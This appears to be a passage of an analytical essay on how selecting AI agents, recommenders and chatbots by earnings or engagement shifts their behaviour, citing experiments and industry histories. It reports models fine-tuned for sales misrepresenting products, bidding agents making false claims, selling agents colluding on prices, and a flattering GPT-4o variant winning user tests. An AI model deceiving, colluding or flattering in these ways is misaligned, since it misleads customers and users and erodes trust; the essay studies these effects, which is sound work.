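Selection alone does not explain how prompts were repaired in a programming task. One agent had kept requesting expensive evaluations of code changes that made no difference. Its successor's prompt told it to run cheap checks first and to request an evaluation only if an improvement seemed likely. The model that wrote this prompt had information about what went wrong, so the repair was closer to design than to blind variation. The working prompts printed in the paper deal with filings, algebra and code, and never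 mention wealth or bankruptcy. An agent following them would have the task as its goal, and money would affect only which prompts survived.

The finance economy also didn't converge on one kind of agent. When the researchers added a generalist that could use all four research tools, it multiplied briefly and then fell back to a single copy, while two kinds of specialist grew to five to eight agents each. The generalist's prompt had filled up with general cautions, while the specialists' prompts had become more precise about the typical mistakes of their own tools. A company that selects its agents by earnings might also end up with several types that depend on each other.

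### Fine-tuning and self-revision under competition

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned models to win over an audience. A small open model wrote two sales pitches for the same product from Amazon. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the pitch most of them preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou did the same with campaign statements and social media posts.

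These models had instructions to write a pitch that would encourage customers to buy, or a post that would get the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts they had received. GPT-4o then checked the pitches and posts for misrepresentation and other harms.

| Model and training method | Sales contests won against the original model | Pitches flagged for misrepresentation, before and after |
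|---|---|---|
| Llama, customers' choices | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen, customers' choices | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |

Misrepresentation rose in all four cases, but only by one to five pitches per thousand. It rose most in the Qwen models, whose sales hardly improved, so the figures don't show misrepresentation rising steadily with sales. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but those numbers come from two different Llama models. The one with the larger gain in sales had a 5.7 percent rise in misrepresentation, which is less than the variation between repeated checks.

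The results for social media were less consistent. One Qwen model won 57.5 percent of its contests for likes, and the share of its posts with invented figures rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. The Llama model trained in the same way won 52.4 percent, but its share of such posts fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent.

The side effects of optimizing for approval depend a good deal on the audience. El and Zou repeated their experiments with a second simulated audience, which they described by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies. Populist language in campaign statements rose with both audiences, as did misrepresentation in sales on average. But with the second audience, campaign disinformation no longer rose on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

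The sales gains carried over to human judges, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), almost the same rate as simulated customers. But the judges only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. In one of El and Zou's examples, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone although the product description never mentioned silicone. A real buyer who found that the case was made of something else could return it.

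In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents competed for a contract by submitting proposals to a simulated client. Each agent had a private profile of its actual abilities, and its stated goal was to win. The pressure came from self-revision, in which an agent reviewed what had happened after competing and rewrote its own instructions. When the rules allowed deception, Qwen3-Max won 12 percent of contracts before revision and 56 percent after it, and it also made more false claims after revision.

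The experiment does not show that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, as Ying and colleagues call it, because it has no population in which one strategy replaces another, and each agent revised its instructions only once. Revision also did not create the deception, since each of the six models had already included at least one falsehood in 84 percent or more of its single-proposal bids, even without permission to deceive. This fits poorly with the premise that agents start out with human scruples. They may have learned how human contractors write bids along with the human rule against lying.

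Yingtao Tian's 2026 study of collusion, as Pilgrim and colleagues describe it, is another case of revision. A separate language model wrote strategic guidance for two selling agents, which used it to coordinate their prices. Because the agents were following written advice, the study provides little evidence about agents that don't know what is being selected. But it shows that prompts adapted for profit can lead sellers to cooperate at their customers' expense.

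### What an experiment in a real market would have to show

All of these competitions were simulated, so they do not show how real owners choose agents or how real customers respond. El and Zou note that real users could draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims, which might reduce the harm.

A test in a real market could borrow its structure from Pilgrim and colleagues. For example, an insurer with 30 regional offices could run 20 variants of a claims-settling agent in each office. Every month, ten offices would replace their lowest earners with altered copies of their highest earners, ten would replace the same number at random, and ten would change nothing. Whoever alters the prompts must not know which offices are selecting on earnings, because they might otherwise add profit goals to the prompts. Agents in the same office would soon share ancestors, so the experiment would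 have only 30 independent results, no matter how many claims the agents handled.

To show that selection is the cause, the trial would have to find that earnings rise more in the first group than in the second, and that the surviving variants keep their advantage with new claimants, since some of last month's top earners will only have been lucky. It would also have to last long enough for appeals and lawsuits to affect recorded earnings.

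The insurer would also need to measure behavior it doesn't pay for, such as how often agents deny valid claims or mislead claimants about their rights. Reviewers should not know which office a conversation came from. If justified and unjustified denials both increased in the selecting offices, but random replacement changed neither, that would be good evidence of a correlated trait. If earnings rose only because the agents worked faster and made fewer mistakes, selection would have raised profit without harming claimants.

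Even a clear success inside one insurer would not show what happens to the whole market. An agent that wins customers from a rival raises its owner's earnings but lowers the rival's, and Willis and colleagues found that copying the better earner can leave everyone poorer. The experiment would also have to measure competing firms' earnings.

It would also need evidence about what owners do when no researcher tells them which agents to replace. Some may keep an agent because their staff are used to it, or because replacing it would mean rebuilding the software around it. Firms' records of which variants they retired, and why, could provide this evidence without an experiment.

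## Recommender systems and chatbots selected for engagement

For more than a decade, social media companies have chosen between versions of their recommender systems, the programs that decide which posts or videos each user sees. They have chosen largely by engagement, meaning measured use of a product, such as clicks, viewing time or return visits. The companies' own posts, leaked memos and former employees describe many of these choices. A firm that sells advertising usually earns more when people stay longer, though engagement is not the same as profit.

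### How a feed is built

To build a feed, a recommender system first uses a model trained on past behavior to estimate how likely a user is to click, reply to or keep watching each post they could see. In April 2023, Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

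A formula then combines the predictions into one score, and the posts with the highest scores go to the top:

score = sum of (weight of each action × predicted chance of that action)

People at the company choose the weights, which can greatly affect which posts appear first. In 2018 Facebook adopted an internal point system, which Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described from leaked documents in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, and a significant comment 30. If a ranker used these points as weights, a family photo with a 20 percent chance of a like and a 0.5 percent chance of a significant comment would score 0.35. A provocative post with a 4 percent chance of a like and a 3 percent chance of a significant comment would score 0.94, so it would appear above the photo even though far fewer people would like it.

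Finally, engineers adjust the model or the weights and run an A/B test, and managers keep the version that does better on the metrics they care about. In Twitter's internal tests, people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking than with the newest tweets first. Paul Covington, a Google engineer who helped design YouTube's recommender, said at a conference in 2017 that the product division tells the engineers which metric to increase, "and then we go and increase it."

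A ranker like this is a poor match for the agents in the market argument. It scores every post and picks the highest, so it is a narrow explicit maximizer, and it is trained directly on engagement. It is more like an agent fine-tuned on earnings than one that follows human heuristics and happens to earn well. Selection happens when managers choose between rankers or decide that they have been measuring the wrong thing.

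### YouTube changes its target

YouTube once trained its recommender to maximize clicks. Cristos Goodrow, who took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, described the result in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Views shot up, which looked like success, but the total included clicks on videos that disappointed users. A user who wanted footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch, find a man in his living room talking about the fight, and then try another video, and another.

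On March 15, 2012, YouTube switched its recommender's target from clicks to watch time, which can reverse the ranking of two videos. Suppose a misleading video and one with real footage each appear in a thousand people's suggestions. The misleading video gets 100 clicks, but people leave after half a minute, so it produces 50 minutes of viewing. The real footage gets 40 clicks, but people watch for six minutes, so it produces 240 minutes.

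YouTube's views fell by about 20 percent in a day, but just as many people kept visiting, and they watched for longer. In a post that August, YouTube summed up the result as "less clicking, more watching" and welcomed it because viewers seemed happier and there were more opportunities to earn revenue. In an interview with WNYC Studios, Goodrow compared clicks to a shop's record of which camera most people buy, and watch time to hearing from customers how much they liked the camera afterwards.

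YouTube then set a company-wide goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in October 2016. A 2019 Bloomberg investigation, which ran in the Daily Herald as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, drew on more than twenty current and recent employees. It described leaders who were unable or unwilling to act on warnings because they feared losing engagement. Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer who left Google in 2016, had proposed that YouTube keep videos that came close to breaking its rules but stop recommending them. YouTube rejected the proposal, but adopted much the same policy in January 2019.

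YouTube disputed that it put engagement above everything else. A spokeswoman said that since 2017 it had also ranked videos by a measure called "responsibility", based partly on surveys. In a later post about its recommender, YouTube acknowledged that people sometimes regret what they watch. It asks some viewers to rate videos, counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict everyone else's ratings. It also reported that demoting borderline videos, such as conspiracy theories, had led to a 70 percent drop in US viewing of them through recommendations from channels people don't subscribe to.

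These changes did less harm to the business than the earlier resistance might suggest. YouTube reported that total watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months when it demoted tabloid-style videos. If that is right, a recommender designed to maximize watch time had not reached the maximum, like Alchian's grasshopper on a rock that wasn't the highest. Many advertisers also refuse to appear beside borderline videos, so those videos can hold attention without making money. An owner who selects on engagement may therefore fail to maximize profit even if the selection works perfectly.

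### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook changed its ranking in early 2018, after a year in which people commented, liked and reshared less. Internal documents seen by CNN's Rachel Metz show that the company came up with the plan quickly, in December 2017. The new target was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Facebook scored these with the point system described above and adjusted the points for how well people knew each other.

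Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but value it more, because research suggested that passive viewing was worse for them than contact with friends. According to the memos that Hagey and Horwitz read, falling engagement was another reason. Staff worried that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

By the company's own measures, the change worked. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on the site, as Facebook had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and daily use mostly improved. Users also found posts from close contacts more meaningful. In surveys that summer, however, many said their feeds had become worse.

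Facebook's data scientists blamed the weight on reshares in particular, because false, hostile and violent material was unusually common among reshared posts. They proposed removing a boost for posts that people were likely to reshare in long chains, and Facebook did so for health and civic topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked to go further. She wrote that Zuckerberg was open to a test, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

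Facebook knew about a harmful side effect and would remove it only if doing so didn't lower the metric much. This is strong evidence against the idea that foresight alone will make owners select for good conduct. But in August 2021, Facebook announced wider tests of a feed that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the drawbacks of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits for such sensitive topics.

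### The people who make the content

The people who post on these sites are a closer parallel to AI variants than the ranking algorithms are. They have their own motives, such as winning an election or warning others about vaccines, and don't need to care whether Facebook or YouTube makes money. The feed gives a bigger audience to whoever holds attention. Showing someone's posts to twice as many people is much like running twice as many copies of an agent.

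YouTube's 2012 change was this kind of selection. Creators of misleading videos lost much of their audience almost immediately, and one phoned Goodrow to complain that he had quit his job and could no longer pay his mortgage. Creators whose videos people watched to the end did well without changing anything.

Twitter's ranking also gave some speakers more reach than others. In an experiment reported in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), the company showed some users the newest tweets first and compared them with users of the ranked feed. About two million users took part, according to the summary in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025). Ranking amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but there was no evidence that it amplified extreme groups. If nobody at Twitter intended this, political leaning was a correlated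 trait.

However, people who make content also adapt deliberately. YouTube found that some had shortened their videos and others had lengthened theirs in the hope of ranking higher, and it warned that neither approach was reliable. One Polish party's social media team estimated that Facebook's ranking change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack opponents harshly, but "you use what works."

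Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about similar pressure in the fall of 2018. A BuzzFeed list titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed's videos about animals and self-care had trouble getting noticed. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." BuzzFeed had a reason to complain because it had lost traffic, but Facebook's researchers had found the same pattern among other publishers.

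Price's equation can separate selection from adaptation. Suppose a calm party and an angry party each get 1,000 views a day, and a new ranking moves 400 views from the calm one to the angry one. Angry posts rise from 50 to 70 percent of all views, although neither party has changed its posts, and the equation's covariance term captures this rise. If the calm party then makes a third of its posts angry, the total reaches 80 percent. The extra 10 points fall under the equation's other term, which covers change within each party. For AI agents with fixed weights and prompts, only the 20-point rise from moving views would apply directly.

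YouTube once considered strengthening these incentives with a plan called Project Bean, which would have paid video makers according to how many people watched and for how long, even if their videos carried no ads. One person who worked on it thought the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones would have become one of the best-paid people on the site. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, rejected the plan in 2017, partly because he feared it would feed people more of what they already believed, according to two people familiar with the discussion. Another person said the plan was rejected because it was too complex.

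### What users want and what they click on

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each user, they collected the top ten tweets in the user's engagement-ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order. The table shows how ratings differed between the two sets, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary).

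| Rating | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the tweets in Twitter's ranked feed overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order. Readers felt both happier and angrier with the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make them happier and less angry, because Twitter tests whether its rankings bring people back.

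The researchers also ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted. Anger and hostility fell, mostly because the new ranking removed tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. An owner who ranks by surveys instead of clicks may therefore solve one problem and make another worse.

The audit compared tweets at a single point in time, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It also can't show how ranking had already affected what people wrote. If years of engagement ranking had led users to write angrier tweets, the newest-first feed would be angrier too, and the comparison would understate the effect of ranking.

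### Experiments with the algorithm switched off

Studies of whether ranking changes people's politics have often found no effect. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment during the 2020 US election that gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the sites. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. The experiment detected no significant effect on polarization or political attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshares, political ads or some posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on such attitudes.

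A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, may explain part of this. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) randomly assigned 4,965 users to the ranked or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks in 2023. They analyzed users separately according to which feed they had used before. Switching from the newest-first feed to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect on political views. Neither switch affected party identification or hostility between the parties.

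The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was turned off. Experiments that only remove a ranker can therefore miss its earlier effects. A trial of AI agents could have a similar problem. If an insurer stopped selecting agents by earnings and saw no change, the earlier selection might still have mattered, because the agents that spread under it would still be in use.

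The largest recent experiment tested feeds designed for goals other than engagement. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people to the usual feed or to one of five alternatives, with changes such as promoting constructive posts or adding reliable news.

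On average, the alternatives reduced an index of polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. They also narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. These effects are small, though American polarization on that scale has grown by only about 0.6 degrees a year. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for opponents or support for political violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences.

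Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. So a company can make its feed less divisive without losing much attention, and on X it may gain some. The effect on engagement may also vary over time. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimated that a newest-first feed would raise engagement in about a third of the months it studied.

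None of these user experiments could measure the full effect on people who post, because users in both the experimental and control groups saw posts by politicians and publishers who were writing for the ordinary feed. If Facebook changed the ranking for everyone, the Polish party would have a reason to change its posts too. The null results are good evidence against large, quick effects on individual voters' attitudes, but they provide little evidence about which publishers and parties would gain or lose an audience over several years.

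### Chatbots that keep people talking

Some chatbot companies have selected for engagement just as openly. Chai Research runs an app where people talk to characters who act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company got users to talk longer without changing the chatbot.

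The chatbot was a small open model, GPT-J, fine-tuned on novels and other literature because ordinary dialogue had made it dull. The company trained a second model, called a reward model, on millions of logged replies to predict whether a user would keep talking. At each turn, the chatbot wrote four replies and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest. Conversations became about 51 percent longer in one test and 70 percent longer at best.

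In a thirty-day trial, Chai compared three reward models with the unassisted chatbot. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
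| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring users back. A company that wanted users to return but selected a model by conversation length would therefore have picked the worst one. Irvine and colleagues treated longer conversations and returning users as signs that people enjoyed themselves, and did not test whether the extra conversation was good for them.

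In one way, this is a purer example of selection than a social media feed, because the model that wrote the replies was never trained on the app's selection criterion, yet the replies that reached users were more engaging. But the app selected single replies rather than whole model variants, and it used a model trained to predict engagement to choose them. Someone who counts that second model as part of the agent could fairly call the combination an engagement maximizer. Stronger selection, from sixteen candidate replies instead of four, made conversations about another 14 percent longer, but writing the replies took four times as much computing.

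### How the flattering version of GPT-4o won

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is closer to the market argument, because the company chose between finished variants by how users responded. OpenAI gave a detailed account a week after the release in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave another in the New York Times report *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

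Some of the flattery came from training. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, along with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. An owner who tests changes to an agent one at a time could likewise miss a harmful combination.

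The rest came from selection. Engineers made many candidate versions, kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those with a small share of users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, which it calls a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was off. One team member said it prolonged conversations too readily and praised users extravagantly, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's milder account is that some testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) during hands-on testing. In both accounts, the favorable results from users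 outweighed these concerns. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have blocked the release, although its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

The GPT-4o update reached all users on Friday, April 25, and users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

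This history fits selection better than the history of feeds does, but not perfectly. The thumbs-up ratings trained HH directly to win approval, so users' liking for it was partly a result of optimization. But OpenAI doesn't list daily return visits among its training signals, so HH may have gained from them without any training to bring people back. HH went from a small test group to every user partly because people liked its insincere praise, which comes close to a counterexample to Boudry's claim that deception doesn't affect a deployed model's spread.

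The withdrawal supports Boudry's point that people remain in charge of which models spread. Within days, OpenAI removed a version that had won the company's own test. But it acted after a public embarrassment, and the version it restored, GG from late March, also flattered people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG because going back further would have lost its improvements in mathematics, science and coding, which is partly why the flattery stayed in use.

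The consequences may have been serious for a few users. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to the hospital and three died. Some of these crises might have happened anyway, so the cases can't establish how many flattery caused. Earlier, OpenAI and MIT had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though lonely people may also use it more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the safety researchers suggested reminding people to take breaks during very long sessions, but the idea made no progress for months. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough.

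OpenAI then moved away from flattery, at some commercial risk. It promised to block a launch over a model's behavior even when A/B tests looked good, and in August it released GPT-5, which flattered people less and was better at recognizing distress. Some users found the new model cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, including a 5 percent increase in daily users by the end of the year. If flattering variants bring more people back, they will again do better in A/B tests on daily use.

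## How far one round of selection can shift a population of agents

Livestock breeders have long had the same problem as an owner with a hundred variants. They can see how well each animal does, but not how much of its advantage it will pass on. The formula they use is called the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential

In symbols, R = h²S. If the chickens in a flock weigh 2 kilograms on average and the breeder keeps birds that average 2.6, the selection differential S is 0.6 kilograms. If their chicks grow to an average of 2.2, the response R is 0.2 kilograms and the heritability h² is one-third. The rest of the parents' advantage came from things like good feed or combinations of genes that broke up when the birds mated.

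For AI agents, S is the average recorded earnings of the variants an owner copies minus the average for all the variants it tried. Heritability is the fraction of that difference that the copies repeat with new customers. The equation follows from Price's if this fraction is constant. Unlike mating, exact copying preserves every useful combination of prompt lines. But heritability can still be low because recorded earnings include luck, such as meeting more customers who were about to buy anyway.

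### More variants, smaller gains

The size of S depends on how widely recorded earnings vary and on how many variants the owner compares. If earnings follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the owner copies only the best of n variants, the average results are:

| Variants compared | Lead of the best over the average, in standard deviations | Most information the choice can convey, in bits |
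|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 13.3 |

Going from 10 variants to 100 adds almost one standard deviation, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.6. Chai found a similar limit when its chatbot app chose among more candidate replies. The last column is log2(n).

The size of the shift depends on the assumption of a bell curve. If a few variants earn far more than the rest, as in an exponential distribution, the best of 100 is 4.2 standard deviations above the average and the best of 1,000 is 6.5. Searching widely then raises earnings much more than it would under a bell curve. Nobody has published the shape of the distribution for deployed agents.

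### Luck in the sales figures

If a shop tests 100 variants of a sales agent on 1,000 customers each, much of the difference in their recorded sales rates will be luck. Suppose the variants sell to 5 percent of customers on average, and their true sales rates have a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. With 1,000 customers per variant, chance alone gives each recorded rate a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Because variances add, true differences between variants account for only about a quarter of the variance in the recorded rates, so h² is about 0.25.

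The best-looking variant will have a recorded rate of about 7 percent. Its true rate will be about 5.5 percent. In units of the true differences between variants, the owner has gained:

√h² × 2.51 = 0.5 × 2.51 ≈ 1.25 standard deviations

An owner who expected 2.51 will be disappointed and might wrongly blame the copying. But at 5.5 percent, a single round has still increased sales by a tenth.

Testing each variant on more customers raises heritability, but an owner with a fixed number of test customers can then try fewer variants. With 100,000 customers to divide up, the shop would get:

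| Variants | Customers for each | Share of recorded variance that is real | True sales rate of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 25% | 5.50% |
| 50 | 2,000 | 40% | 5.57% |
| 25 | 4,000 | 57% | 5.59% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 77% | 5.54% |
| 5 | 20,000 | 87% | 5.43% |

Testing about 25 variants works best, though anything from 10 to 50 does nearly as well. A business with only a few thousand customers a year can't select this precisely on its own. It could still copy the kind of agent that did best in a larger company's tests, or buy one from a supplier that pools results from many businesses.

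All of this depends on assigning customers to variants at random. If the owner gives one variant the rich neighborhoods and another the poor ones, the first will keep earning more however long the test runs. The lead will look reliable, but it will disappear when the owner copies that variant to the rest of the city.

### How far other traits move

Selection on earnings also moves correlated traits. If a trait's correlation with true earnings is r, it shifts by:

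√h² × lead of the best × r × standard deviation of the trait

If r is 0.3 and the other numbers stay the same, the trait moves by 0.3 × 1.25, or about 0.38 standard deviations. If the shop's variants exaggerate in 10 percent of conversations on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the winner will exaggerate in about 11.5 percent, a difference few owners would notice. Ten such rounds would bring the figure to 25 percent if each round had fresh variation and the correlation held.

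To prevent this, suppose the shop can measure exaggeration accurately and rules out the half of its variants that exaggerate most. It then picks the best seller among the remaining 50. By the same arithmetic, that variant's true sales rate is about 5.33 percent instead of 5.50, so the shop gives up a third of the gain, and exaggeration falls to about 7 percent. At a correlation of 0.3, owners who want both honesty and sales can get much of both. This supports Boudry and Friederich's view that breeders can select for docility, though a shop with very thin margins may need the last third of the gain.

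Some correlations are much stronger, such as the 0.82 between accuracy and token use in the arithmetic market. Selection on one could be expected to move the other about four-fifths as far. Pilgrim and colleagues warn that other correlations may be harder to foresee. Among their examples are models that were fine-tuned on insecure code and then misbehaved in ways unrelated to code.

### When selection runs out of variation

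If the shop replaces all 100 agents with exact copies of the winner, the next round of selection will produce no response, because heritability will have fallen to zero. The copies' recorded sales will still differ, and the owner may copy the new top performer, but the differences will be due entirely to luck.

Keeping several variants delays the point at which selection runs out of variation. The recorded scores of the top ten of 100 average 1.73 standard deviations above the population mean, compared with 2.51 for the winner alone, but keeping all ten preserves differences for the owner to select on in the next round. Animal breeders make the same compromise, and their herds still tend to reach a plateau when the useful genetic differences are used up.

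If a program then rewrites the winning prompt in 100 ways and the results vary as much as the original variants did, another round could add another half a point to the sales rate. But random changes tend to harm a good prompt more than a mediocre one. Once the average rewrite lowers the sales rate by half a point, selection only makes up for that loss, and the rate stops rising even though the variants still differ.

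Selection also can't favor a behavior that no variant has. Blume and Easley point out that if no firm maximizes profit, the market can't select one that does. Similarly, if all of an insurer's agents explain the appeals process, the insurer will never learn from selection alone how much it could save by having them not mention it.

Fine-tuning can use much more of the test's information than selection can. Each of the shop's 100,000 test customers either bought something or didn't. At a sales rate of 5 percent, each outcome carries about 0.29 bits, so the test produced up to 29,000 bits. Choosing one variant out of 100 uses at most 6.6 bits. Reinforcement learning can connect each outcome to the conversation that led to it and adjust millions of weights at once, which can also produce behavior that none of the original variants showed. Much of the 29,000 bits is noise about which customers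 happened to be in the mood to buy, so fine-tuning's real advantage is smaller than the ratio of these figures, but it is probably still large. An owner who wants to raise profits quickly would therefore fine-tune as well as select.

### How strongly markets select among firms

No published study gives these quantities for deployed AI agents, but economists have measured them for firms for decades. Productivity varies widely even within an industry. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that in the average American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India, the ratio is more than five.

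Typically, 60 to 80 percent of a plant's productivity advantage remains a year later. Syverson also reports that more productive businesses are more likely to survive, a finding he calls robust across almost every country, period and industry. So some selection does take place, as Alchian and Friedman expected.

Market selection hasn't closed the productivity gaps between plants in the same industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How does productivity vary by establishment?* (2024) compares US plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles of their industry. The more productive plant produced about 2.3 times as much per hour of work in 1987, and about 2.6 times as much in 2021. Some of this gap reflects better machinery, but the gap in output relative to all inputs also grew slightly, from about 1.6 to 1.7 times. Either selection is weak, or new differences appear as fast as it removes old ones.

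A wide gap is ambiguous because the breeder's equation implies that an industry with more variation can improve faster. Two industries in Bureau of Labor Statistics data fit this pattern. Beverage makers differ a great deal from one another, and their industry's productivity rose by 23 percent between 1987 and 2021. Makers of truck trailers and vehicle bodies are much more alike, and their industry's productivity rose by less than 2 percent. Two industries are too few to prove the pattern, and the beverage makers may have improved for some other reason.

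A more direct test is whether efficient firms grow faster, and the evidence weighs against strong selection. *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), a study of Italian and French industrial firms by Bottazzi, Secchi and others, found that efficient firms were persistently more profitable, but that productivity and profitability were only weakly related to growth. Differences in productivity explained only about 3 to 5 percent of the variance in growth rates.

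Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, followed this up with 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. They separated each industry's productivity growth into improvements inside firms and shifts of market share between firms, and found that improvements inside firms mattered more. The connection between a firm's productivity and its growth was again weak in all four countries, though somewhat stronger for small and medium-sized firms. The general pattern was the same in Britain and the United States, where freer markets might be expected to strengthen the connection.

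Weak selection in one year could add up over time if more productive firms keep their lead. If productivity explains 4 percent of the variance in growth, the correlation is about 0.2. Growth rates in the French sample had a standard deviation of around 20 percent, so a firm one standard deviation more productive than its rivals would grow about 4 points faster in a year. If that lead lasted ten years, the firm would end up nearly 50 percent bigger than an average firm that started at the same size. But if only 70 percent of its productivity lead survives each year, the extra growth falls to 2.8 points the next year, then 2.0, and never totals more than about 13 points. This rough calculation combines different measures from different countries, but it suggests that fading advantages are as much of an obstacle to selection as slow growth.

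### Reasons to think the link is stronger

These studies probably understate selection somewhat, because they mostly measure output by revenue, as few data sets record physical quantities. Suppose one bakery makes 110 loaves with the same ingredients and labor its rival uses to make 100. If it charges 90 cents a loaf and the rival charges a dollar, it takes in $99 to the rival's $100 and looks slightly less productive. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson used separate data on prices and quantities and found that efficient producers do tend to charge less. Earlier research had therefore mixed up the effects of efficiency and demand on survival and made both look smaller than they are.

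Markets select on profitability, and efficiency is only one part of that. An inefficient firm with loyal customers can outlast an efficient but little-known one. Similarly, an owner may copy an AI agent that uses twice the computing power of another if it persuades customers to place larger orders. Weak selection on productivity therefore doesn't rule out stronger selection on profit, although the Italian and French study found that profitability also had little effect on growth.

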